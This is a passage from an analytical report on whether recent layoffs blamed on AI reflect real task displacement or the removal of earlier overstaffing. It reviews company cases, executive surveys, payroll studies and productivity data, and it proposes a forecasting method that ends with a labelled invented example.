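| Block | 3,835 | 13,000 | From over 10,000 to under 6,000 | Mostly slack removal that AI prompted or sped up, with some displacement |
| Amazon | 800,000, mostly outside offices | 1.6 million | 30,000 of about 350,000 corporate jobs | Mostly slack removal, possibly to help pay for AI |
| Salesforce | 49,000 | 79,000 | Support from 9,000 to 5,000 | Mostly displacement, with an unknown amount of slack |
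| P&G | 97,000 | Over 108,000 | 20 to 30% of product supply by 2030 | Planned displacement, partly by machines that aren't AI |

The last column is a judgment, and the Amazon entry is the least certain. None of the four companies has published the data needed to turn these descriptions into percentages.

Layoffs blamed on AI may also be the result of offshoring. When a company lays off a clerk in one country and hires one in another, the job was not slack, because the firm still pays someone to do it, and AI didn't take the work either. An outsider who sees only the domestic payroll will find a firm with fewer employees, higher profits and new software. In 2025, the Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, of making Australian staff redundant while advertising similar jobs at its Indian subsidiary.

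### What executives say in surveys

Individual cases are a poor sample, because journalists write about the dramatic ones. Surveys cover more firms. For the best-known survey on the motives for layoffs, published in *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan questioned 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organizations had made small or moderate staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21% said they had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual for the same reason. Only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI already in use.

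If these figures are right, anticipatory cuts are far more common than displacement. The 21% and 2% aren't fully comparable, because the 2% covers only large reductions, but the gap is still wide. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that under the headline of these announcements, companies usually write "We expect that AI will cover this work", because they think investors want to hear it.

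The absolute levels in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey are harder to believe. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at almost the same time, and over 90% saw no effect of AI on employment. The two surveys can't describe the same population of firms. Yotzov and colleagues used panels that central banks and universities run to represent whole economies, including many small firms that barely use AI. Davenport and Srinivasan also asked specifically about cuts made in anticipation of AI, and an executive who had cut staff for several reasons could reasonably say yes. Their survey is more useful for comparing motives among firms that have cut staff than for estimating how many have.

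In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that only 1% of service firms in its regional survey had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier, though 13% expected to do so in the next six. The survey covers New York and northern New Jersey, and it predates nearly all of the growth in Challenger's count. Even so, the earlier 10% is a reason for caution about expectations, because if AI layoffs had been a steady trend, the share should not have fallen by nine points while the tools were improving.

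Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 350 executives at large companies. About 80% of the companies trying out AI agents and similar automation had reduced staff, and reductions were about as common at companies with high returns as at those with low or negative ones. If AI were doing the work of the people who left, cuts should be more common where AI worked best. The lack of such a pattern suggests that many firms cut jobs before they knew how useful the AI was. But Gartner counted whether firms cut jobs, not how many they cut, and returns on software can take years to appear.

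Several other polls get more attention than they deserve. Resume.org, which sells résumé help, reported that 59% of US hiring managers emphasize AI when they explain layoffs because it is viewed more favorably than financial problems. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that over half of the business leaders who had made people redundant because of AI thought they had made the wrong decision. These results may be true, but the companies earn money when people worry about their jobs or regret their planning, and they seldom publish enough about their respondents for anyone to check them.

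### The AI washing dispute

In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that firms weren't replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Ben May, its director of global macro research, suspected that some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to NewsNation, by blaming technology instead of past overhiring. Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is an excuse is a cruder version of this argument.

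Oxford Economics noted that AI accounted for only 4.5% of announced cuts in 2025, but that argument is out of date because the share was 21% in the first 11 months of 2026. It also argued that productivity growth would be speeding up if AI were replacing workers at scale, but removing slack would speed it up too. Besides, the layoffs are too few to show up in national productivity. The 142,393 cuts blamed on AI in 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs, so even if AI had taken over all of that work, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%. National productivity is good evidence that AI hasn't replaced millions of people, but it can't show whether Block or Amazon was honest about the reason for its layoffs.

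Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that there was some AI washing and also some real displacement. OpenAI profits if employers believe that AI can replace staff, so his admission of AI washing carries more weight than his claim of displacement. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that "we are not seeing" workers replaced en masse in the data. She was answering claims of mass replacement, and a few hundred thousand displaced people could be hard to find in such a large labor market.

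There is a reasonable case that firms also understate AI's role. One reason is Challenger's suspicion about "technological update". Another comes from New York State, where employers have had to state on their mass-layoff notices since March 2025 whether automation or new technology was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box, according to Bloomberg. Sceptics can read this as proof that companies stop blaming AI when they have to do so on a government form. But companies also have good reasons not to tick a box that could attract regulators, unions and reporters, and they can usually cite another cause.

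The largest gap in the Challenger count is probably displacement that is never reported as an AI layoff. When Salesforce stops replacing support engineers who leave, it has no layoff to announce. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Many customer service agents work for outside contractors, which may cut jobs without mentioning AI when a client needs fewer agents. The count also includes thousands of jobs that P&G has not yet cut.

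Both sides can be right, because companies may overstate AI's role in layoffs to one audience and understate it to another. At Amazon, Galetti praised AI in October, when investors would also be reading, and left it out in January, after months of criticism. The direction of the error depends on the audience, so the errors don't cancel out and a forecaster can't correct the count of layoffs blamed on AI by a fixed percentage.

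### How investors reacted

If companies blame AI to please investors, their share prices should rise when they do it. Block's shares rose by more than 20% in the hours after it announced its cut. A gain that large looks like a strong incentive to blame AI, especially for a company whose stock had lagged, but Block also published good results and a higher profit forecast that afternoon. It expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and investors may have cared only about the savings, not the reason for the cut.

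Analysts at Goldman Sachs looked at layoff announcements in late 2025 and found that the companies' shares fell by 2% on average, even though many had given reassuring reasons such as automation. The analysts thought investors didn't believe those explanations. Block may be an exception, and an executive who copied it might be disappointed. Executives can still act on what they think investors want, and one big success probably influences them more than an average.

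### Companies that hired people back

For forecasters, rehiring is the most useful event that can follow a layoff. If a company has to refill a job within a year, the job was not slack, and AI was not doing the work.

The clearest case is Commonwealth Bank, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologized and admitted that it had not considered everything relevant to its business. If the union had been weaker, the 45 jobs would still be counted in the statistics as displaced by AI.

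Klarna's reversal was only partial. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later, mainly because it stopped hiring. In 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, which still handled most chats. Some of the work had moved to AI, but less than Klarna had estimated.

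Beyond such cases there are mostly predictions. Gartner expects half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI to rehire by 2027, and Forrester, another research company, expects half of all layoffs blamed on AI to end in quiet rehiring, abroad or at lower pay. Only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed had cut staff because of AI, so half of that group would be about 10% of those surveyed.

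Rehiring after layoffs blamed on AI also has to be compared with the usual rate, because companies have always rehired some of the people they lay off. Visier, a workforce software company, examined its clients' records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5% of people who had been laid off later returned to the same employer. That rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a small recent rise. However, it doesn't count jobs refilled by new people, such as when a company lays off a clerk and hires a lower-paid replacement.

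## What do payroll and firm data show once other causes are considered?

Payroll records cover everyone a firm pays, so they also reflect job cuts that companies don't announce. Researchers can use them to check whether employment has fallen in the jobs where AI could be replacing people. The records don't give the reason for a fall, so slack remains a possible cause.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

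The most widely discussed payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample at any one time. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and looks at how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

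They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while it grew by about 10% in the other three. By 2026, the two most exposed groups had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the other groups since 2022. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

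The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left their employers fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Changes in base pay differed little by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

A firm that removes slack without dismissing anyone would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a bank has 400 analysts, ten of each age from 22 to 61, and needs only 390. It hires nobody for a year, and the ten oldest retire. The bank now has 30 analysts aged 22 to 25 instead of 40, while every other age group is the same size as before, because younger colleagues have moved up into it. A 2.5% cut in staff, all of it slack, has reduced the number of young analysts by 25%. The lack of a gap among older workers is therefore weaker evidence for AI than it seems, because a hiring freeze for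 any reason affects the youngest group first.

Slack less easily explains why employment changes differ between two kinds of AI use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations by whether people hand a task to the model or work on it with the model. For each standard deviation by which an occupation's AI use leaned toward handing tasks over, employment fell by about 10% among workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4% among those aged 26 to 30, and barely changed among older workers. Employment did not fall in occupations where people mostly worked with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs.

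Overhiring alone gives no reason to expect this pattern, but slack could still contribute to it. The tasks people give to a model are often routine, such as writing standard reports, and a firm looking for savings may find that it can do without these same tasks. Payroll records look the same whether AI now writes an unread report or the firm has stopped producing it.

### Which controls deal with slack?

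Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for occupational characteristics or excluding some data. None of the tests was designed to measure slack, but some would remove part of its effect. The table gives the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

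| Test | Gap, in percentage points | Does it deal with slack? |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18 | No |
| Adjust for sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | Only slack in rate-sensitive occupations |
| Adjust for remote work | 15 | Only slack in remote jobs |
| Adjust for the share of graduates | 9 | Partly, if slack is greatest in graduate jobs |
| All three adjustments | 8, not statistically significant | Partly |
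| Leave out computer occupations | 19 | Removes programmers at every firm |
| Leave out technology firms | 17 | Removes the best-known overhirers |
| Compare jobs within the same firm and month | About 7 | Removes slack spread evenly across a firm |

The two tests that leave out data use a slightly different set of firms, for which the unadjusted gap is 19 points. Both tests are good evidence that the results don't depend on companies such as Amazon and Meta hiring too many programmers. But banks, insurers and consultancies could also have had too many staff in 2022. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the offices that grew after states weakened the threat of takeovers belonged to manufacturers.

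The comparison within firms is the most demanding. It measures whether a firm's exposed jobs shrank relative to its other jobs in the same month, so anything that affects the whole firm equally cancels out. Suppose a retailer employs 100 young people in its head office and 100 in its warehouses, and lets the total fall by 20 because it has more people than it needs. If the surplus was spread evenly, both groups shrink by 10% and the comparison correctly shows no gap. If it was all in the head office, that group shrinks by 20% and the warehouses stay the same. A reader could easily attribute this 20% gap to AI because office work is more exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't remove causes that are specific to an occupation.

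This method can also remove part of AI's effect on employment. If a chief executive freezes hiring across the whole company to pay for AI, headcount falls equally in every job and the effect cancels out of the estimate. The result is therefore closer to a measure of task displacement than of all the job losses AI causes.

The estimate from this method is also less stable than the others. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of about 12% for the most exposed group. With better matching of job titles to occupations and data through June 2026, the same method gives a decline of about 5%, which is not statistically significant. Looser rules on which firms to include give about 7%, which is statistically significant. The second most exposed group shows a steadier decline of 11 to 13%. If AI were the only cause, the most exposed jobs should have declined the most,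 though exposure scores are rough enough to put some occupations in the wrong group.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, which may be the most important result for slack. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. If the share of graduates in an occupation mostly reflects how much its work relies on textbook knowledge, then education is part of how AI affects jobs, and the adjustment removes a real effect. If graduate jobs were declining for other reasons, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. Slack would be one of those other reasons. If unneeded jobs are mostly in offices, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's results imply, the share of graduates is a rough proxy for slack.

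In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference. In occupations where under 30% do, employment fell in the exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, a difference visible up to age 30. Exposed jobs that many people do without a degree include office clerk, bank teller and receptionist. A cause that affects all graduate jobs alike, such as slack or a general slowdown in office hiring, would fit the first group. The pattern in the second group looks more like task displacement, though call centers and back offices may have overhired too.

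Studies disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and the hiring of young people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online career profiles and job ads, found that the link largely disappears once they adjust for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP's records and found that the link with AI became stronger and the one with remote work faded. The specifications were nearly identical, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

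Their data from before ChatGPT offer the best check on the overhiring explanation. Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, as offices kept people on and restaurants closed. By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly where it started, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. If exposed jobs had only been returning to normal after the pandemic, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

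This is good evidence against the simplest version of the overhiring story, at least for these firms. It doesn't rule out slack, because firms may already have had more staff than they needed in 2018–19. A company that had 15% too many office staff before the pandemic could go well below its old headcount without losing output. The figures are also relative, so they wouldn't show overstaffing in exposed jobs in 2022 if warehouses and restaurants were equally overstaffed.

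### Interest rates or AI?

The main challenge to the study concerns timing. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analyzed 238 million US job ads and found that ads for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that firms could not have replaced people so quickly. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software that March, and it released a business version of ChatGPT in August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of US companies with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services.

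Two economists at Google think interest rates are the more likely cause because jobs exposed to AI are more often in industries that depend on cheap capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed. Ads for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect junior ads to fall more if AI mainly replaced beginners. Google sells AI and has an interest in the public blaming something else, but the economists' timeline for 2022 and early 2023 is difficult to dispute.

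Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that jobs exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap at 18 points. However, the sensitivity measure is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which were strongest in goods-producing industries. It may miss the effect of higher rates in 2022, which made investors less willing to fund unprofitable software companies.

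In the comparison within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that the earlier declines were probably due at least in part to other causes. This substantially weakens the case for dating AI's effect on jobs from November 2022.

Their strongest reply is that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, although interest rates had stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. In the bank example, the gap among analysts aged 22 to 25 would stay at 25% for three more years after the freeze and then disappear as the missing recruits reached 26. A one-time freeze can therefore explain a persistent gap but not a growing one, so firms must have kept hiring relatively few young people into exposed jobs well after 2023.

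Higher rates might have started a process that continued without them. A firm that has a lot of slack and removes it only as people leave may hire very little for years. A bank with 400 analysts that needed only 350 would take five years to reach that number if ten retired each year and were not replaced. But most firms lose far more people each year than that, so slack should run out sooner, and a gap that is still growing after four years is harder to attribute to slack alone. If the gap keeps growing through 2027 and 2028, the slack explanation will become much weaker.

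Sweden offers another test, because its central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Economists writing in ProMarket examined all the vacancies on the public employment service's website and found little evidence that the fall in job ads followed ChatGPT's release rather than the rate increases. Job ads are an imperfect measure of hiring, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

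### Does the gap appear outside ADP's clients?

ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average US firm and have more employees in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero.

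The ADP data and the survey roughly agree on professional services, information and finance. In these sectors, young people's employment growth was lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, by 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. In education, health care and public administration, the ADP data showed a 7-point gap in the same direction, but the survey showed young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs. Some of this difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey.

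The evidence that AI is displacing young workers is most consistent in the industries where slack is also most plausible. Information and finance grew quickly when interest rates were low, and they employ many of the office workers whose output is hard to measure. If AI were displacing young people wherever it could do their work, there should also be an employment gap in hospital billing offices and government departments. Those employers may be slower to adopt AI, but many were also short of staff after the pandemic and so had less slack to remove.

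Government payroll records partly support the ADP results. Tucker (2026), in a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern by age and industry. Fewer young people were entering exposed industries, and interest rates played only a limited role. The records don't include occupations, so they can't be used to distinguish a bank's programmers from its guards. An industry that had overhired would also look the same as one replacing people with AI.

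The Dallas Fed also found that employment fell only among young workers in exposed jobs. It fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labor force, as new graduates do, and not because of layoffs. This agrees with the ADP data on hiring.

Researchers disagree more about what happens to the graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. The result held when the paper also counted people who said they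 wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

Both findings could be true. If a fifth of graduates have the most exposed degrees and their employment falls by 5 points, employment among all graduates falls by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. The survey would also count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop as employed.

Among workers of all ages, the changes are small. The US government considers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, the fall was 1.6%. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs, and Salesforce and Klarna reported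 using AI in these kinds of work.

More recent payroll figures point the same way. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a decline. By October, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the data with ADP, described the decline as deepening and saw weak signs of it among workers up to age 34. Those signs could mean that AI is starting to affect more experienced people, but one would also expect them as the age groups that firms didn't hire in 2022 and 2023 get older.

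### Firms that adopt AI are different to begin with

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether a particular firm uses AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't seems more direct, but firms choose whether and when to adopt, and their reasons often affect hiring too.

The bias can go in either direction. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and hire ten people in the same month, so AI appears to create jobs. An old insurer may buy AI in the same year it removes slack, so AI appears to destroy jobs. If a study includes equal numbers of each kind of firm, the average estimated effect could be zero even if AI had a large effect at every firm.

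Kharazian and colleagues counted a firm as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Before adoption, the typical adopter's headcount was growing by 6.0% a year, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. About 34% of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with fewer than 10% of never-adopters.

To reduce this bias, the researchers compared firms with others that spent similar amounts on AI but adopted it later. The 10% growth in headcount at heavy spenders comes from this comparison. Lighter spenders, who paid an average of $2.78 per employee per month, showed no significant change. But the method can't remove the effect of whatever led a firm to adopt when it did, such as a funding round. Heavy spenders' growth also differed significantly from their comparison group's in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months checked.

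These heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, so 10% is fewer than three people. A firm of 27 people that is growing by 9% a year probably has little slack, and if AI makes its staff more productive, it can sell more and hire. The result is weak evidence about a company with 50,000 employees, several layers of management and flat sales. A forecaster who applied it to such a company would probably be too optimistic.

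Slack is less of a confounder in data on freelancers. Firms usually pay them for a finished piece of work, so there are no idle hours to remove, and no severance costs that would keep unneeded people in place. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms adopted AI more intensively and cut their spending on freelancers. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

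Firms may still have commissioned work they didn't need, or moved some work to their own staff. If AI now does all the work the freelancers did, it does so for about 3% of the price, which is possible for short texts and simple images but hard to believe for everything firms buy from freelancers. Some of the saving is probably slack in purchasing, meaning work that firms stopped ordering when they looked at what they were paying for. The study covers only spending on freelancers, so it can't give a displacement rate for employees.

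Denmark has the best data for linking AI use to individual workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared people whose employers encouraged AI chatbot use with people whose employers did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Workplaces that adopted AI didn't create or eliminate jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark whether or not their workplaces had adopted AI.

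The Danish finding on young workers is the strongest evidence here that something other than AI can produce the pattern in the ADP data. Its main weakness is that the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves, while the ADP comparison within firms shows a significant decline only from 2024.

Slack could also partly explain why the estimated effects in the Danish data are zero. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. If their employers kept everyone and produced the same amount, that time became slack, and recorded hours didn't change.

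*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with firms' choice to adopt AI. It uses patent text to estimate how exposed each firm's tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023, and finds that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. To separate the effect of AI from firms' other reasons for changing, it uses their past recruiting from particular universities, which made it easier for some firms than others to hire people with AI skills. Slack does not bias the estimate if this recruiting is unrelated to how many unneeded staff a firm has. That is plausible for a firm that happened to recruit from a university that later became strong in AI, but less so if the best-known universities mostly supply large, profitable firms that can afford extra staff. Nearly all of the study period also predates generative AI.

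### Does national productivity show large cuts?

Displacement and slack removal both raise output per hour, so national productivity data can't show how much each contributes, but the data do limit how large the combined effect can be.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. If firms had cut 5% of their labor over three years without losing output, the cuts would have added about 1.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Growth from all other sources would then have been only about 0.4% over the year, far below its usual rate.

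Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear break in national employment trends after ChatGPT's release. Their data end in 2025, but the ADP figures through June 2026 also show no widespread job losses, so neither AI nor slack removal has yet cut employment on a national scale.

Productivity growth of 2.1% is still compatible with the whole employment gap among young workers. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. About 57% of those jobs, or 4.2% of all jobs, were in the two most exposed groups, so a 19% shortfall there amounts to about 0.8% of employment. Even if firms had lost no output by leaving those jobs unfilled, productivity growth would have been only about 0.2 points a year higher, which is too little to notice in a figure that often changes by more than that between quarters.

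National productivity figures can also hide changes that matter for a forecast, since they may barely move if some firms remove slack while AI creates new slack at others. They can also overstate gains at first, because salaried staff may cover for departed colleagues in unrecorded hours, and cuts to research reduce sales only later. So if productivity speeds up in 2027, part of the gain could be temporary.

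## How can a forecast separate AI displacement from slack removal?

A forecaster can partly separate the two causes because some firms had far more staff than they needed in 2022 and still barely use AI, while some lean firms use it every day. The forecaster first measures how much slack each firm had before AI, second measures how much AI it uses, third compares job changes across firms that differ in both, and finally projects the AI and slack parts of the change by separate rules. The payroll studies include versions of the second and third steps, but none measured how much slack a firm had, so the first step needs the most new work.

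### Measure slack before AI

The records used to measure slack should end by late 2022, before generative AI could free up people's time. A forecaster who used a 2026 figure could mistake slack that AI created for a separate cause of job losses.

Overhiring is the easiest kind of slack to estimate. A forecaster can compare a firm's headcount growth from 2019 to 2022 with its sales growth, adjusted for the firm's price increases. Suppose staff grew by 40%, sales by 30% and prices by 12%. The firm sold about 16% more output, so it used 21% more staff per unit. If it still needed as many people per unit as in 2019, 17% of its 2022 staff were surplus. Without the price adjustment, the estimate would be 7%.

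| Measure of slack before AI | Main flaws |
|---|---|
| Headcount growth beyond sales growth, 2019 to 2022 | Misses slack that existed in 2019. Counts people hired for products that weren't yet selling. Understates slack at software firms, which should need fewer people per dollar of sales as they grow. |
| Overhead staff (head office, HR, finance, legal) compared with similar firms | All the similar firms may have too many staff. Firms that outsource these jobs look lean. Some firms face more regulation than others. |
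| Layers of management compared with firms of the same size | Complex businesses need more layers, and Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers were more profitable. Misses slack among frontline staff. |

Using two measures of slack together, and keeping only the firms on which they agree, reduces the errors. If each measure puts a fifth of firms in the wrong group and the mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on 68% of firms, and only about 6% of those will be in the wrong group. The forecaster loses about a third of the sample. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a firm preparing for growth may hire ahead of sales and add managers at the same time, which could lead both measures to count it wrongly as slack.

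### Measure AI use, not exposure

Exposure scores are a poor substitute for data on actual AI use. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations. An index that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%.

Asking firms whether they use AI isn't enough to separate displacement from slack removal. In US estimates that Kharazian and colleagues collected from around the end of 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% if larger employers counted for more. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives put the share at about 78%. A forecaster could therefore count the same firm as a user or a non-user, depending on the question. A yes may also mean little, since Baslandze and colleagues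 describe adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms and consisting mostly of subscriptions.

Spending on AI per employee is a better measure, and each expense has a date. But it misses staff who use free tools, and a firm can pay for licenses that nobody uses. Usage records come closest to what a forecaster needs. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on ChatGPT records to compare use across job functions, seniority levels and managers, among firms at the same stage of adoption. Records from one product miss a firm's use of others, but they can show, for example, that its support staff use AI daily and its accountants rarely do.

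The forecaster should also separate the effects of AI from those of other software. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on tasks and labor demand, reports that across US sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialized software. A forecaster who compares sectors would therefore attribute to AI job losses that ordinary software caused. Comparing firms in the same sector with similar cloud spending would remove some of this error.

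### Compare firms that differ in both

The simplest version sorts firms into four groups, by high or low slack and by whether they use AI in earnest. The yearly change in jobs at a firm is then

job change = a + b × AI + c × slack + d × (AI × slack)

where AI and slack are each 1 or 0. Here, a is the change at lean firms without AI, b is the extra change from AI alone, c is the extra change from slack alone, and d is whatever more happens when a firm has both. Leaving out d amounts to assuming that slack and AI never reinforce each other, although there are several ways they could, such as a firm reorganizing once to deal with both.

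Firms in the four groups should be alike in industry, size and past growth. It also helps to compare firms that use AI with firms that will adopt it later, as Kharazian and colleagues did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can still be distorted by firms' reasons for adopting AI, poor measurement, anticipation and effects on other firms. Measuring slack accounts for only some of firms' reasons for adopting.

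Anticipation and effects on other firms can both make AI's effect look too small when firms with AI are compared to firms without it. A bank that freezes hiring because it plans to buy AI next year still counts as a firm without AI, so its freeze lowers job growth in that group. An insurer without AI may lose customers to a cheaper rival that uses it, and then lay people off. AI caused those layoffs, but the comparison counts them as losses that would have happened anyway.

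### Signs inside the firm

Records from inside a firm can show whether its cuts look like task displacement or slack removal.

| What to check | Suggests task displacement | Suggests slack removal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cuts fall | Tasks for which the firm has deployed AI, with more cuts where it uses AI more | Departments that grew fastest from 2019 to 2022, including those without AI |
| When they happen | After AI has started to do the work | Before AI does the work, or regardless of it |
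| Work volume per remaining worker | Rises where the firm uses AI, above any earlier level | Returns to an earlier level, with or without AI |
| An outage of the AI system | Unfinished work piles up | Little changes |

Work volume per remaining worker rises after either kind of cut, so the forecaster needs to compare it with the volume workers handled before AI. Suppose an insurer's ten claims clerks each handled 40 claims a day in 2022, down from 50 in 2019. If the insurer installs AI and cuts to eight clerks, each handles 50, the same as in 2019 without AI. If it cuts to five, each handles 80. Unless the claims have become simpler or the checks looser, the software must be doing part of the work. On these figures, at least two of the five lost jobs were slack and up to three went to AI, since the office may already have had slack in 2019. The forecaster should also count claims the AI settles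 without a clerk, because if AI takes the easy claims and leaves clerks the hard ones, volume per clerk could fall even as AI replaces people.

Many firms won't have kept such counts. Elena Magrini of Lightcast advises companies to choose a specific problem and test AI against the status quo, and a company that did this would have before-and-after figures. Human Resources Director says that if a company can't name the work its plan changes, the plan looks a lot like cost cutting. Looking for that information in a layoff announcement is a reasonable first check, but a company may have good reasons not to publish it.

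When a company cuts jobs in a department that doesn't use AI, AI isn't doing the work there, but it may still have played a part in the decision. For example, the company may close its events team to help pay for AI. To detect this, a forecaster needs to compare the company's cuts with those at similar firms that overhired as much but spend little on AI.

*Execution and Evaluation* tested whether job cuts follow AI use across industries. If AI were replacing people, occupations that consist mostly of carrying out work should have shrunk faster in industries that use more AI. Between 2022 and 2025 they didn't, whether AI use was measured by industries' earlier hiring of AI specialists or by their later adoption of AI. This is some evidence against large-scale displacement in those years, but industry averages could hide displacement at the few firms that used AI most.

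### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Four groups of firms employ the same number of people, and the table gives their yearly change in jobs.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low slack | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| High slack | −2% | −5% |

Lean firms without AI lose 0.5% of their jobs a year for ordinary reasons. Lean firms with AI lose 1.5%, so AI alone adds 1 percentage point to the loss. High-slack firms without AI lose 2%, so slack alone adds 1.5 points. If these effects were additive, high-slack firms with AI would lose 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3%. They lose 5%, so the combination of AI and slack adds another 2 points.

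A forecaster who ignored slack would compare all the firms with AI, which lose 3.25% on average, with all those without it, which lose 1.25%. AI's effect would appear to be −2 points, twice its effect alone. Controlling for slack without including the combined term would still give −2 points, because the groups are equal in size, so AI use is unrelated to slack.

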